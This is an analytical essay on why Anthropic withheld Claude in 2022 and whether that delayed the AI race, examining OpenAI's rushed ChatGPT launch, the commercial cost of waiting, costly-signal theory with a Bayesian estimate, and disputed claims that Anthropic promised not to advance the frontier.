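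The Slack version fits awkwardly with Anthropic's stated concern about a race. A company whose main worry was alarming its rivals would have been wise to keep Claude away from outsiders, especially an investor in startups, whose staff know many people in the industry. Anthropic may have trusted its testers to be discreet, or may have thought that a quiet trial would not set off the kind of frenzy that a public launch would. Both are reasonable, but they suggest that Anthropic was somewhat worried about a race and did not treat secrecy as essential.

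Anthropic's leaders have given two different conditions for release. In 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic waited until someone else released a model. In 2023 the company said that it released Claude once the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed. ChatGPT met both conditions, so its release doesn't show which one Anthropic was applying, but other releases could have met only one. Meta, a rival, had released a weak public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which did nothing to close the gap. The OpenAI model that finished slightly ahead of Anthropic's in Stanford's tests was on sale before ChatGPT, though it caused no frenzy.

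If those tests were a fair measure, there was no gap by November 2022, and a company following the 2023 rule could have released Claude before ChatGPT. Anthropic may have had a stronger model than the one Stanford tested, or may have judged the gap by how well a model holds a conversation. If neither is true, Amodei's rule of waiting for a rival is a better description of what Anthropic did than the company's original rule.

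Anthropic would have had a strong financial motive to start selling a product that winter even if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT. FTX, which had supplied most of Anthropic's funding, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. Anthropic already had the $500 million, but it could no longer expect more from its biggest backer and would need new investors to keep training larger models. A product with paying customers makes it much easier to attract them. None of the five accounts mentions FTX as a reason for releasing Claude in March 2023, and Amodei has not said how long he would have waited if ChatGPT had not come out.

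## Whether holding Claude back delayed the race

In an interview quoted by NDTV, Amodei said of ChatGPT's launch, "And then we waited, someone else did." He said that the arms race was then on and Anthropic could release its own model. Several journalists have reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did because it had heard rumors about Anthropic's chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic helped start the race it wanted to avoid, even though it had not released Claude.

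### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI had its own chatbot well before the rumors. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), its builders said it grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team put a similar conversational interface on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. Early testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that the testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. For a while OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but it lacked the right data to train them.

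OpenAI cared more about GPT-4, a much stronger model that finished training around August 2022, and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Then in mid-November, executives told staff to release a chatbot built on the older GPT-3.5 within two weeks. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose reported this in a February 2023 column, which the blogger Tony (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose wrote that some executives worried rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. ChatGPT launched 13 days after the order, so the order came around 17 November.

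Roose did not say which rivals the executives had in mind, but Reuters did in a June 2026 report carried by Inside Retail. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumors of Anthropic's project spurred Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. One of the four recalled that staff suddenly had two weeks to ship the chatbot.

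Two books give similar accounts. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) says in the chapter *Hello, ChatGPT* that rumors about Anthropic spurred OpenAI to compete, though it dates the announcement to staff to early November. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) adds that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release when OpenAI rushed to launch first.

All of these accounts rely on unnamed people, and some of the journalists may have talked to the same ones. The people who have spoken under their own names give other reasons:

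- Brockman told Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026 that he wanted to test the systems for serving a chatbot before GPT-4 arrived in March. He did not mention Anthropic.
- In January 2023 he had described the launch to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary", a last attempt to find a use for a project that had disappointed.
- Two researchers told The Verge that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had the deciding vote. He and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly.
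- On the company's own podcast, OpenAI (2025) had Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explain that the team wanted feedback as fast as possible and that the coming holidays forced it to get something out.

These reasons explain why OpenAI wanted to launch a chatbot, but most of them would have applied equally in October or January. They do not explain why staff who had been working towards GPT-4 all year suddenly got a two-week deadline. Turley has described the work as a 10-day sprint, according to Lenny's Newsletter. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and had not yet tested the system's security. The night before the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions and got acceptable answers to about five, and the company was still debating whether to go ahead. A sudden fear of being beaten explains this hurry better than a wish to test servers.

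OpenAI also has a reason to leave the rumors out, since a company that wants to be known for careful deployment would rather not say that rumors set its schedule. The rumors probably brought the date forward, but the other reasons were also real, and OpenAI might have released some chatbot before March even if it had heard nothing about Anthropic.

### What OpenAI could have learned about Claude

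In 2023, people in AI safety argued about whether word of Claude had reached OpenAI. One suspected that someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, and had been so impressed that it led to much of the work on ChatGPT. This critic gave the idea about a 30% chance, but thought the possibility made it unclear whether holding Claude back had done much to prevent a race. Another replied that OpenAI might well have felt more pressure because of Anthropic, but that OpenAI was responsible for launching ChatGPT. In this person's view, the wave of excitement would not have come for a while if OpenAI had kept its chatbot private, as Anthropic did.

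The reply is a good answer to the question of blame, since Anthropic did not make OpenAI launch anything. But Amodei claims that waiting gave the world more time, and whether it did depends on how OpenAI behaved, whoever was responsible.

The suspicion that Claude's abilities impressed OpenAI is harder to believe than the later reports about rumors. By the time of the launch, OpenAI had been using GPT-4 internally for about three months. Brockman recalled in Stratechery that once a new model arrives, his colleagues see only flaws in the old one and can't imagine anyone wanting to use it. They would not have learned much from a model that was probably no better than GPT-3.5. They also did not need Claude to learn how to build a chatbot, since they had been working on one for months and Anthropic had published its method in April.

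OpenAI could not tell whether Anthropic was about to launch. Nobody has said publicly how the rumors spread, but they could have spread in many ways. Outsiders had been using Claude in Slack for months, including people at Y Combinator, which Altman used to run. Crowdworkers had talked to Anthropic's assistants every week. Stanford published its HELM evaluation, with an Anthropic model near the top, on 17 November, the same day Altman gave his order, by Roose's count. That is probably a coincidence, since HELM was about language models in general and no account of the launch mentions it.

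Holding back a model can keep rivals calm if they don't know it exists, or if they know and trust the company not to release it. OpenAI apparently knew that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic meant to hold it back. In the stag hunt, where each lab does whatever it expects the other to do, a lab that waits without saying so gives its rival no reason to wait. Anthropic could have announced that it was holding back, but that would have revealed to every other company that it had something worth holding back.

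### Counting the months

The case for Amodei's claim depends on what the actual launch is compared with. The table dates the start of the race to the day a chatbot becomes popular with the public, which is a reasonable simplification. Capelouto (2023) reports that ChatGPT's launch led to an "arms race" among the big technology companies to release competing bots. Google declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI.

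| What Anthropic does | When the race starts | Difference from what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude at the start of June 2022 | June 2022 | 6 months earlier |
| Releases Claude at the end of August 2022 | End of August 2022 | 3 months earlier |
| Holds Claude back, but rivals hear of it (what happened) | 30 November 2022 | None |
| Keeps Claude secret, or never builds it | 14 March 2023, with GPT-4 | About 3½ months later |

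Waiting delayed the race by three to six months compared with releasing Claude in the summer, but the race started 104 days earlier than it would have if OpenAI had heard nothing about a chatbot from Anthropic.

These two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Judging whether Amodei was right not to release Claude, once the company had built it and people were talking about it, requires comparing what happened with a summer release, while judging whether Anthropic slowed the race overall requires a comparison with a world without Claude. It is quite possible that holding Claude back was better than releasing it and that its existence still sped up the race. A lab that had kept its chatbot entirely to itself would have done better on both comparisons, but it would have gone without testers' reports on how the model behaved.

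Amodei's estimate that the world "probably" gained "a few months" fits well with a possible release at the end of August. Mann has claimed a gain of six months, the most the dates allow. For that to be right, Anthropic would have had to be able to launch within about two months of its April paper, when it had hardly begun building the systems to serve a large public. If the alternative was a smaller release to approved customers, perhaps possible by October, holding Claude back gained only about two months, and such a release might not have started a boom at all.

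### Whether Claude would have caused a boom

The gain from waiting depends mainly on the assumption that a Claude released in 2022 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. Amodei suggested this when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic "arguably had the opportunity" to "seize the ChatGPT moment". This is very hard to judge, because ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who made it.

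There is decent evidence that holding Claude back did not delay the race, because a language model with a chat window was clearly not enough to start a boom. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022, and it drew almost no attention. Meta's BlenderBot flopped that summer, and in November Meta took down Galactica, a bot for scientific text, after three days because it produced false research. GPT-3.5 had been available to developers for months before ChatGPT launched, and the public hardly noticed.

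ChatGPT's advance was that anyone could use it for free, with no special skill in writing instructions. Capelouto calls this a "user experience breakthrough". Anthropic would have found this hard to match because it had few servers ready and no consumer product. If it had started with approved customers in August 2022, as it did the next March, most people would never have seen Claude.

OpenAI's signs before the launch were hardly better than Anthropic's. The company gave its prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and only about 10% of them used it every day. It also had to pay about 200 testers. In a staff poll, most people guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Since people with experience of chatbots were predicting a modest result, an equally modest prediction for Claude is weak evidence of how it would have done. OpenAI also lacked adequate servers.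 ChatGPT crashed within hours and its login system became a bottleneck, but people kept coming back.

Claude did not need to be popular to start a race, though. If rumors of a chatbot were enough to make Altman order a launch, the release of a real one would surely have been enough too. OpenAI already had its own chatbot and needed only about two weeks to get it out. A small Claude release at the end of August might have led to ChatGPT in the middle of September, and the boom would have followed. The reports about the rumors are therefore awkward for Anthropic, because they suggest that Claude's existence sped OpenAI up, but they also suggest that Amodei was right to fear that a release would.

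This argument is weaker if OpenAI launched for its own reasons. In that case, the OpenAI researchers who wanted a more polished product might have won the debate in September, and the executives might have been content to watch a small competitor sell access to a few customers. Both the gain from waiting and the harm from the rumors thus tend to be larger the more sensitive OpenAI was to Anthropic.

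Suppose there was an even chance that a Claude released at the end of August would have set off the boom right away, by itself or by provoking OpenAI, and that otherwise ChatGPT would have launched on the day it did. Waiting then delayed the boom by about six and a half weeks on average. Suppose too that, if OpenAI had heard no rumors, there was an even chance that it would have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, and that otherwise it would have released ChatGPT at the end of November. The rumors then brought the boom forward by about seven and a half weeks on average. These odds are guesses, and a reader who trusts the Reuters sources more would raise both.

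The March date is also uncertain, because officials had only considered it "at one point" and software launches often slip. The executives in Roose's account were worried about more than one rival, so a rumor about Google or Meta might have had the same effect a few weeks later. A first chatbot built on GPT-4 would also have been much better than ChatGPT was. The boom would have started later but might have been more abrupt, because investors and competitors would have been reacting to a stronger model.

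### Whether a later start means a later finish

Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months assumes that a boom starting three months later would also bring dangerous AI systems about three months later. Some of that delay would probably have lasted, because companies would have gotten money and bought chips later, and Google began to hurry after ChatGPT came out.

But some of the delay would have disappeared. GPT-4, the strongest model of the period, did not depend on the boom. It finished training before ChatGPT came out and was released in March 2023, in line with the plan Roose described. Chip factories and research teams were also improving throughout 2022 regardless of public interest in chatbots, so a later boom could have partly caught up. If half of a three-month delay remained, the race was set back six weeks.

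OpenAI would deny that a delay was a gain. Altman argued before the launch that people needed to get used to AI gradually, before GPT-4 arrived, and that the only way to learn what a model would do to society was to release it. Turley similarly said on OpenAI's podcast that deliberating "in a vacuum" is no substitute for putting a product in front of people. This belief is convenient for a company that sells products, but if early models are mostly harmless, the world may be better off learning from them sooner. The argument is weaker for a launch that a company pulls together in two weeks because it is afraid of a rival. Some OpenAI staff were uncomfortable about releasing the chatbot so fast, and *Hello, ChatGPT* reports that some people who worked on safety did not know it was launching.

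### What the extra months were used for

A three-month delay would have been more useful if the public had known about it. In the autumn of 2022, the public did not know that several companies had capable chatbots in-house, so governments, schools and newspapers could not prepare for them. Public calls to slow AI development came after ChatGPT's launch. Delaying the boom delayed the public's reaction by about the same amount, so governments gained no extra time to prepare.

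Only AI companies and researchers could use the time. Anthropic used some of it to keep testing Claude, work on Constitutional AI and begin the discussions that led to the Responsible Scaling Policy. This work was useful, though it is hard to say how much of it would have happened anyway. A company of about 50 people that suddenly had to keep a popular chatbot running would have had less time for research, as OpenAI found when its staff worked around the clock to keep ChatGPT online.

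Other companies did not know that Anthropic was giving them time, so they are unlikely to have planned around it. OpenAI spent those months testing GPT-4 for its own reasons, then cut short the preparation of the model it actually launched. In the two-week sprint, the ChatGPT team concentrated on red teaming because it had not yet done that part of the work. The team would have had about four months for red teaming if there had been no rumors and the March plan had held.

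## What the decision cost and what it shows about Anthropic

Amodei has called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it, according to NDTV. Perrigo wrote in 2024 that it had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Both were judging the loss after ChatGPT's success, so its size does not show how much Anthropic was willing to give up. That depends on what its leaders thought they were giving up in the summer of 2022, before any chatbot had become a sensation.

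### The cost as it looked in 2022

No forecast that Anthropic made in 2022 is public. The closest substitute is the poll in which most OpenAI staff guessed that ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, would get no more than 50,000 users. To be safe, OpenAI set up enough servers for 100,000. OpenAI had been selling access to language models for more than two years by then. Anthropic had never sold anything, so its leaders probably had no better idea of the demand a few months earlier.

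On a forecast like that, Anthropic gave up very little. Suppose Claude had attracted 50,000 users and one in 20 had paid $20 a month, the price OpenAI later charged for its paid version of ChatGPT. Those 2,500 subscribers would have brought in $600,000 a year, about a thousandth of the money Anthropic raised in April 2022. Running the service could easily have cost more than that. Altman called ChatGPT's computing costs "eye-watering" within a week of its launch.

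But even a small chance of a huge success would have greatly raised the expected loss from not launching. With 100 million users and the same share of them paying, Claude would have earned $1.2 billion a year, more than Anthropic had raised since its founding. Someone who gave this a 10% chance would have put the expected loss at about $120 million a year, and someone who gave it a 1% chance at about $13 million. How much Amodei thought he was sacrificing therefore depends almost entirely on how likely he thought such a success was. The guesses at OpenAI are a poor guide to that, because a person whose best guess is 20,000 users may still think a million possible.

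Amodei had reason to put the chance higher than most people would, having founded a company on the belief that language models would matter enormously. Perrigo's claim that Amodei foresaw "fame and fortune" is weaker evidence, because Perrigo was writing after ChatGPT's success and the phrase could mean something much smaller for a startup of 50 people. Even a runaway success would have been worth less to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because Anthropic did not have the servers to support one.

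As in the stag hunt, Anthropic would lose little by waiting if its rivals waited too, and a lot only if one of them launched first. But a rival that was about to launch would start the race anyway. So the more Amodei expected to lose by waiting, the less good he could expect the delay to do.

### The cost as it turned out

ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users. Claude's audience was far smaller when Amodei conceded the consumer lead in February 2026.

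Losing that lead could hurt Anthropic's business for a long time. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) argues that direct contact with the user has always been the most valuable position in technology, because people who do everything through one product find it hard to leave. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has built up habits and a conversation history there, and may not switch to a slightly better rival.

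The loss is much harder to see in Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI was well ahead at the end of 2025. Its finance chief put its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $20 billion, while the newsletter Memorandum, citing the research group Epoch AI, gives about $9 billion for Anthropic. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, when press reports put OpenAI's above $40 billion. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. The Reuters and Axios figures come from unnamed people, and the two companies may not count revenue the same way, but their revenues now seem roughly equal.

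Anthropic later succeeded mainly by selling to businesses and software developers, who care less about which chatbot became famous first. A hit consumer product in 2022 might have drawn its few engineers away from the work that later proved successful. But early revenue would have helped pay for computing power in 2023 and 2024, which Anthropic had to sell shares to get. By the time of Perrigo's article, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google, who still own their stakes regardless of how well Claude sells now.

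Amodei's word "ceded" also suggests that the consumer lead was Anthropic's to give away, which is doubtful. OpenAI, with Microsoft's backing, could have answered a Claude launch with a free product and many more servers. Anthropic gave up only a chance at the lead, but even a one-in-ten chance at a business that earns tens of billions of dollars a year would be worth billions. Perrigo's estimate is therefore plausible even if Claude would most likely have come second.

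### What Anthropic gained in reputation

Withholding Claude also benefited Anthropic. Altman and others gave warnings similar to Amodei's that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible because Anthropic had withheld Claude. Such a reputation helps a company hire sought-after researchers and gets its executives a better hearing from officials. It may also reassure corporate customers who worry about what a chatbot will say. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money." If he is right, the reputation helped Anthropic recover some of the lost revenue.

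Much of this gain depended on ChatGPT's success. If ChatGPT had drawn 50,000 users and faded, few people would have admired Anthropic for not launching something similar a few months earlier. Anthropic's loss and the admiration for its decision grew together after Amodei had made it, so he is unlikely to have held Claude back for the praise. But many of his admirers are impressed by the size of the loss, and he probably did not know how large it would be.

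### Costly signals

Any company can claim to care about safety, so outsiders learn very little from the claim alone. A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because the sender gives something up to make it, or would lose something by going back on it. The standard example in economics is education. If capable people find a degree easier to get than others do, employers can learn something about an applicant's ability from the degree, even if the studies have no use at work.

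Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, applied this idea to AI and used Claude's delay as one of their cases. They wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and meant it mainly for officials who have to judge what other governments and companies intend.

A signal works only if its price puts off pretenders. Let L be the sales a company loses by waiting and R the value of the reputation it gains. A company that cares only about profit waits if R is greater than L. A company that also wants to slow a race adds the value it places on doing so, S, and waits if R + S is greater than L. Waiting tells the two apart only if

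R < L < R + S.

If L is smaller than R, both companies wait, and if it is larger than R + S, neither does. With R at 10 and S at 30, for example, only one company would wait if the loss were 20, and both would if it were 5.

Imbrie and her co-authors took the four kinds of costly signal they describe from research on international relations. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, derived them by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost.

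| Kind | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the price | Example for AI from Imbrie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investments in models that are easier to interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools for tracking the use of AI chips in data centers |
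| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test AI models |

Quek's example is an American nuclear base in a country the United States has promised to defend. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it for decades is an installment cost. Building bomb shelters for civilians is a reducible cost, because the shelters would spare the government some of the harm if it went to war.

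Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had cost nothing, a little or a great deal. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. The other three kinds affected credibility only when they were high.

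That result fits how people reacted to Anthropic's delay. The delay impressed people by 2023, when its cost looked enormous. It would probably have impressed few in mid-2022, when forecasts would have made the cost look low. The comparison is loose, since Quek's result concerns a territorial dispute rather than a chatbot release. Quek also measured what people believe about a sender, which can differ from what the sender is like.

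### Whether the delay was an installment cost

Imbrie and co-authors classify Claude's delay as an installment cost, a fixed cost that the sender cannot offset over time. They think Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by "absorbing potential future revenue losses". In their view, the company aimed to encourage responsible habits in the industry, not to win customers back later.

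The label has some merit. The losses came later, as ChatGPT's lead grew month by month, and Anthropic could not avoid them by changing its mind once people had gotten used to a rival's product.

But an installment cost is supposed to be one that the sender will pay whatever it does next. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic could have stopped its losses at any time by releasing Claude, and it had made no promise that would have made a release embarrassing. Quek allows for installments that a sender might stop paying, but notes that the sender may then also need to tie its hands for the signal to be credible, which Anthropic had not done.

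It is also unclear when Anthropic sent the signal. If it did so in March 2023, when it first told the public about the delay, the lost months were already a sunk cost, and only the continuing loss of the consumer lead was still to come. Anthropic also recovered some of the money through its reputation, as with a reducible cost. Quek expects most real signals to be mixtures, and this one is best described as a sunk cost followed by a long series of installment costs that nobody could have estimated in advance. Unlike the cost of a nuclear base, which appears in a budget, the cost of not launching Claude can only be estimated by imagining what would have happened if Anthropic had launched it.

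*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie and two co-authors, compares Anthropic's decision with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card describes the risks a developer found in a model and what it did about them. The paper argues that the card was useful to researchers but did less to persuade people that OpenAI took safety seriously, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI also gave up little by publishing the card, since it released the model at the same time. But the card is the better signal in one respect, because anyone can read it and check its claims against the model, while outsiders know of Anthropic's decision only from people with a stake in it.

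### Altman's objection

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the paper. In an email that The New York Times saw, Altman complained that it seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's approach. Futurism reports that he reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to judge what AI developers intend. Altman did not accept this and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

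The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays The New Yorker's claim that Altman then tried to get Toner off the board by misrepresenting to some directors what others had said. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board fired him in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Toner left the board. The quarrel over the paper was one of several between them and probably not the main cause of the firing.

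In the public parts of the email, Altman objected to the harm the paper might do and did not dispute that Anthropic had held Claude back. His anger is also some evidence that a reputation for restraint was valuable by 2023, since he thought praise for a rival's caution could hurt OpenAI with regulators. Toner had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor of the company she helped oversee, but she may have been unhappy with how OpenAI released products. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", and that experience might well have made her view a company that waited more favorably.

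### A signal that few people could see

The delay could not persuade the public of anything while it lasted, because Anthropic did not announce it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says the choice includes how and through which channels to reveal an ability, as well as whether to reveal it. Anthropic's chatbot became known by accident, through rumors, and Anthropic disclosed its restraint only afterwards.

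Secrecy does make the delay better evidence of Anthropic's motives in one way. If nobody knows that a company is waiting, R in the formula above is close to zero, and a company that cares only about its image has no reason to wait. Amodei might have planned to tell the story later, but that would have been a strange gamble, since the story is impressive only if another company's chatbot becomes a huge success. Secrecy therefore largely rules out vanity as a motive, but not convenience. If launching Claude looked like a lot of work for an uncertain return, L was also close to zero, and a company with no interest in safety might have delayed the launch too.

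Anthropic was also deploying Claude within 98 days of ChatGPT's launch, so it never had to hold back a finished product for long while a competitor took its customers. The quick release is not evidence of bad faith, since the race that Amodei says he feared had already begun. But the episode can show only that Anthropic was prepared to give up being first. The delay did not test whether it would accept falling further and further behind.

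Even a sincere sacrifice may be weak evidence of later conduct. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They conclude that sunk and installment costs work badly for this purpose, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from seeming harmless until it is strong, and so will make the same sacrifices. They add that sacrifices that look large today may be trivial compared with what a much more powerful state could gain, and that a state's intentions can change with new leaders or as power changes its current ones.

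The same problems apply to a startup with a chatbot, though the case is much less alarming. A company with about 50 employees and no revenue can be sincere about restraint and then grow to have thousands of employees, large investors and far more to lose by waiting. Nothing Anthropic did in 2022 gave it more to lose by releasing its next model quickly. The praise it received later did so to some extent, because a company admired for its caution has a reputation to lose. This is a mild form of tied hands, and it depends on people noticing when the company stops being cautious.

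### How far the delay should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much depends on what an ordinary company would have done. Call a company willing if it would give up a large advantage for the sake of safety, and unwilling if it would not. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic is one or the other, and thinks a willing company would have held Claude back 90% of the time. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. If an unwilling company would have held it back 30% of the time, the probability that Anthropic is willing, given that it waited, is

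(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

If an unwilling company would have waited 60% of the time, the denominator rises to 0.75 and the answer falls to 60%.

| Chance that an unwilling company waits | Probability that Anthropic is willing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row the delay tells the observer nothing, because both kinds of company would have behaved in the same way.

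The cost as it looked in 2022 helps to decide which row is right. If Anthropic's leaders had been sure that Claude would reach 100 million people in two months, almost any unwilling company would have launched it, and the top row would be about right. If they expected tens of thousands of users, a profit-seeking company could easily have decided that a launch was not yet worthwhile. The billions that Anthropic may eventually have lost do not belong in the calculation, since nobody could have acted on them in 2022.

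There are good reasons to think unwilling companies often waited. Google and OpenAI had both kept chatbots in-house for months, and Anthropic was not ready to serve a large number of users. But it had plenty of money and a model good enough to sell to developers, and many startups in that position would have tried to earn something from it. The chance that an unwilling company would have waited until the end of November was probably above half, so 60% is a more reasonable answer than 75%.

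The estimate also depends on where an observer starts. With the 60% figure, someone who began with a 20% chance that Anthropic was willing would end up at 27%, and someone who began at 80% would end up at 86%. People who already trusted Anthropic and people who already distrusted it could therefore both account for the delay and still disagree almost as much as before. Anthropic's habit of telling the story should not change either estimate, because a willing company and an unwilling one would both have reason to tell it.

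The same calculation can include Claude's quick release after ChatGPT. Suppose a willing company would have released Claude at that point 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 95% of the time. An observer who had been 60% confident that Anthropic was willing would then drop to about 56%. If a willing company would have been just as likely to release it, because the race had already begun, the observer would stay at 60%.

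## Claude 3 and the belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

If holding Claude back showed a lasting willingness to give up an advantage, Anthropic's later releases should show it too. Many people who followed the company believed it would build models near the frontier for its safety research, but would not release one better than its rivals already offered. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model that it advertised as better than its rivals', and some of these people accused it of breaking a promise.

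### The release of March 2023

Anthropic said it deployed Claude in March 2023 because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller. On the forum where Anthropic shared its post, one reader took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of anything the public could use. The reader found this hard to reconcile with a recent remark by an Anthropic employee, who had said roughly that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack to keep its research relevant, but not at the front, to avoid speeding up the race. The reader suggested that Claude was perhaps ahead of public models but not of private ones.

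That was probably correct. OpenAI already had GPT-4, which it released on 14 March, six days after Anthropic's post. Any lead Claude had over public models was therefore gone within a week, and Stanford's tests from the previous November suggest it may not have had one.

The release was consistent with what Anthropic had said, but the condition was very loose. Anthropic did not say how small the gap had to be or how it measured the gap, and nobody outside the company could check. The condition also allowed Anthropic to release a model somewhat better than its rivals' models, which the employee's version would not have allowed.

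Other readers thought Anthropic deserved credit for not launching before ChatGPT, since a startup would normally have rushed out its product for the investment and publicity. One ranked a lab's options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and releasing it. Anthropic's conduct in 2022 comes third of the five. Another reader warned against praising a company for avoiding the worst options if its choice would have looked bad on its own.

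In the same post, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it met safety standards. It did not announce any commitment to stay behind its competitors.

### What people say they were told

The most detailed account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who talked with Amodei at length in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In the forum thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, Gwern recalled understanding that Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models and study them at or beyond the frontier, but would release only "second-best models". As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would wait for another company to raise the level of public models and then catch up, so that it would neither contribute to a race nor become irrelevant.

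Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, had a similar impression. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, he understood from Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." Moskovitz said so in an online comment that is no longer available, and he did not say when the conversation took place. A critic of the company wrote in November 2025 that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same understanding.

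Amodei's public remarks were less definite. In a podcast interview he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build models far bigger than other organizations were building, or stir up excitement about them. He wanted Anthropic to do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art." A listener could easily conclude that Anthropic meant to stay a little behind, but he did not promise that, and a model slightly ahead of the state of the art is still close to it.

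Anthropic apparently never published a promise not to push the frontier. Even the critics angriest about Claude 3 said they knew of no explicit public statement, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the idea as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" and "not a hard public commitment."

The private accounts also differ in what they would rule out. Gwern's version would bar Anthropic from releasing the best public model, while Moskovitz's would bar only a meaningful advance, so Anthropic could release a slightly better model. Both would let Anthropic build any model in private, but the employee's version seems to cover what Anthropic builds as well as what it sells.

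Two people separately heard much the same thing from Amodei, the chief executive, which is hard to dismiss, but how much weight their accounts deserve depends on how many people he talked to. If one listener in ten mistakes a loose plan for a firm policy, the chance that at least two people would do so is about 3% among three listeners and about 82% among 30. The listeners who had understood him correctly would have had no reason to speak up later. The number of such conversations is not public.

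The rumor was also less common than the later argument made it seem. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, wrote in the thread *Anthropic AI made the right call* that he had talked regularly with its senior staff before joining and never heard it from any of them. He could remember only one earlier mention, from someone outside the company who had heard it from another outsider. A participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger did not think this accurately described what the employee had said. He thought the widespread talk in 2022 was of thinking carefully about when to release models, and of advancing their abilities for safety research.

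### The fundraising plans of 2023

Anthropic was telling investors something quite different by April 2023, a month after it released Claude. TechCrunch had obtained the pitch deck that the company showed them. According to AIwire's summary (2023), Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion and had raised half of it from a "confidential investor". In the deck, Anthropic predicted that the next models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

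Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. The company wanted to build a model, provisionally named Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months.

In the deck, Anthropic describes a race with few winners and seeks money to be one of them. Amodei has said that he held Claude back in 2022 because a race would leave too little time to build AI safely. He could have held both views, since ChatGPT had launched in the meantime and he might have concluded that the race was under way whether or not Anthropic joined it. But the deck is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay behind the frontier.

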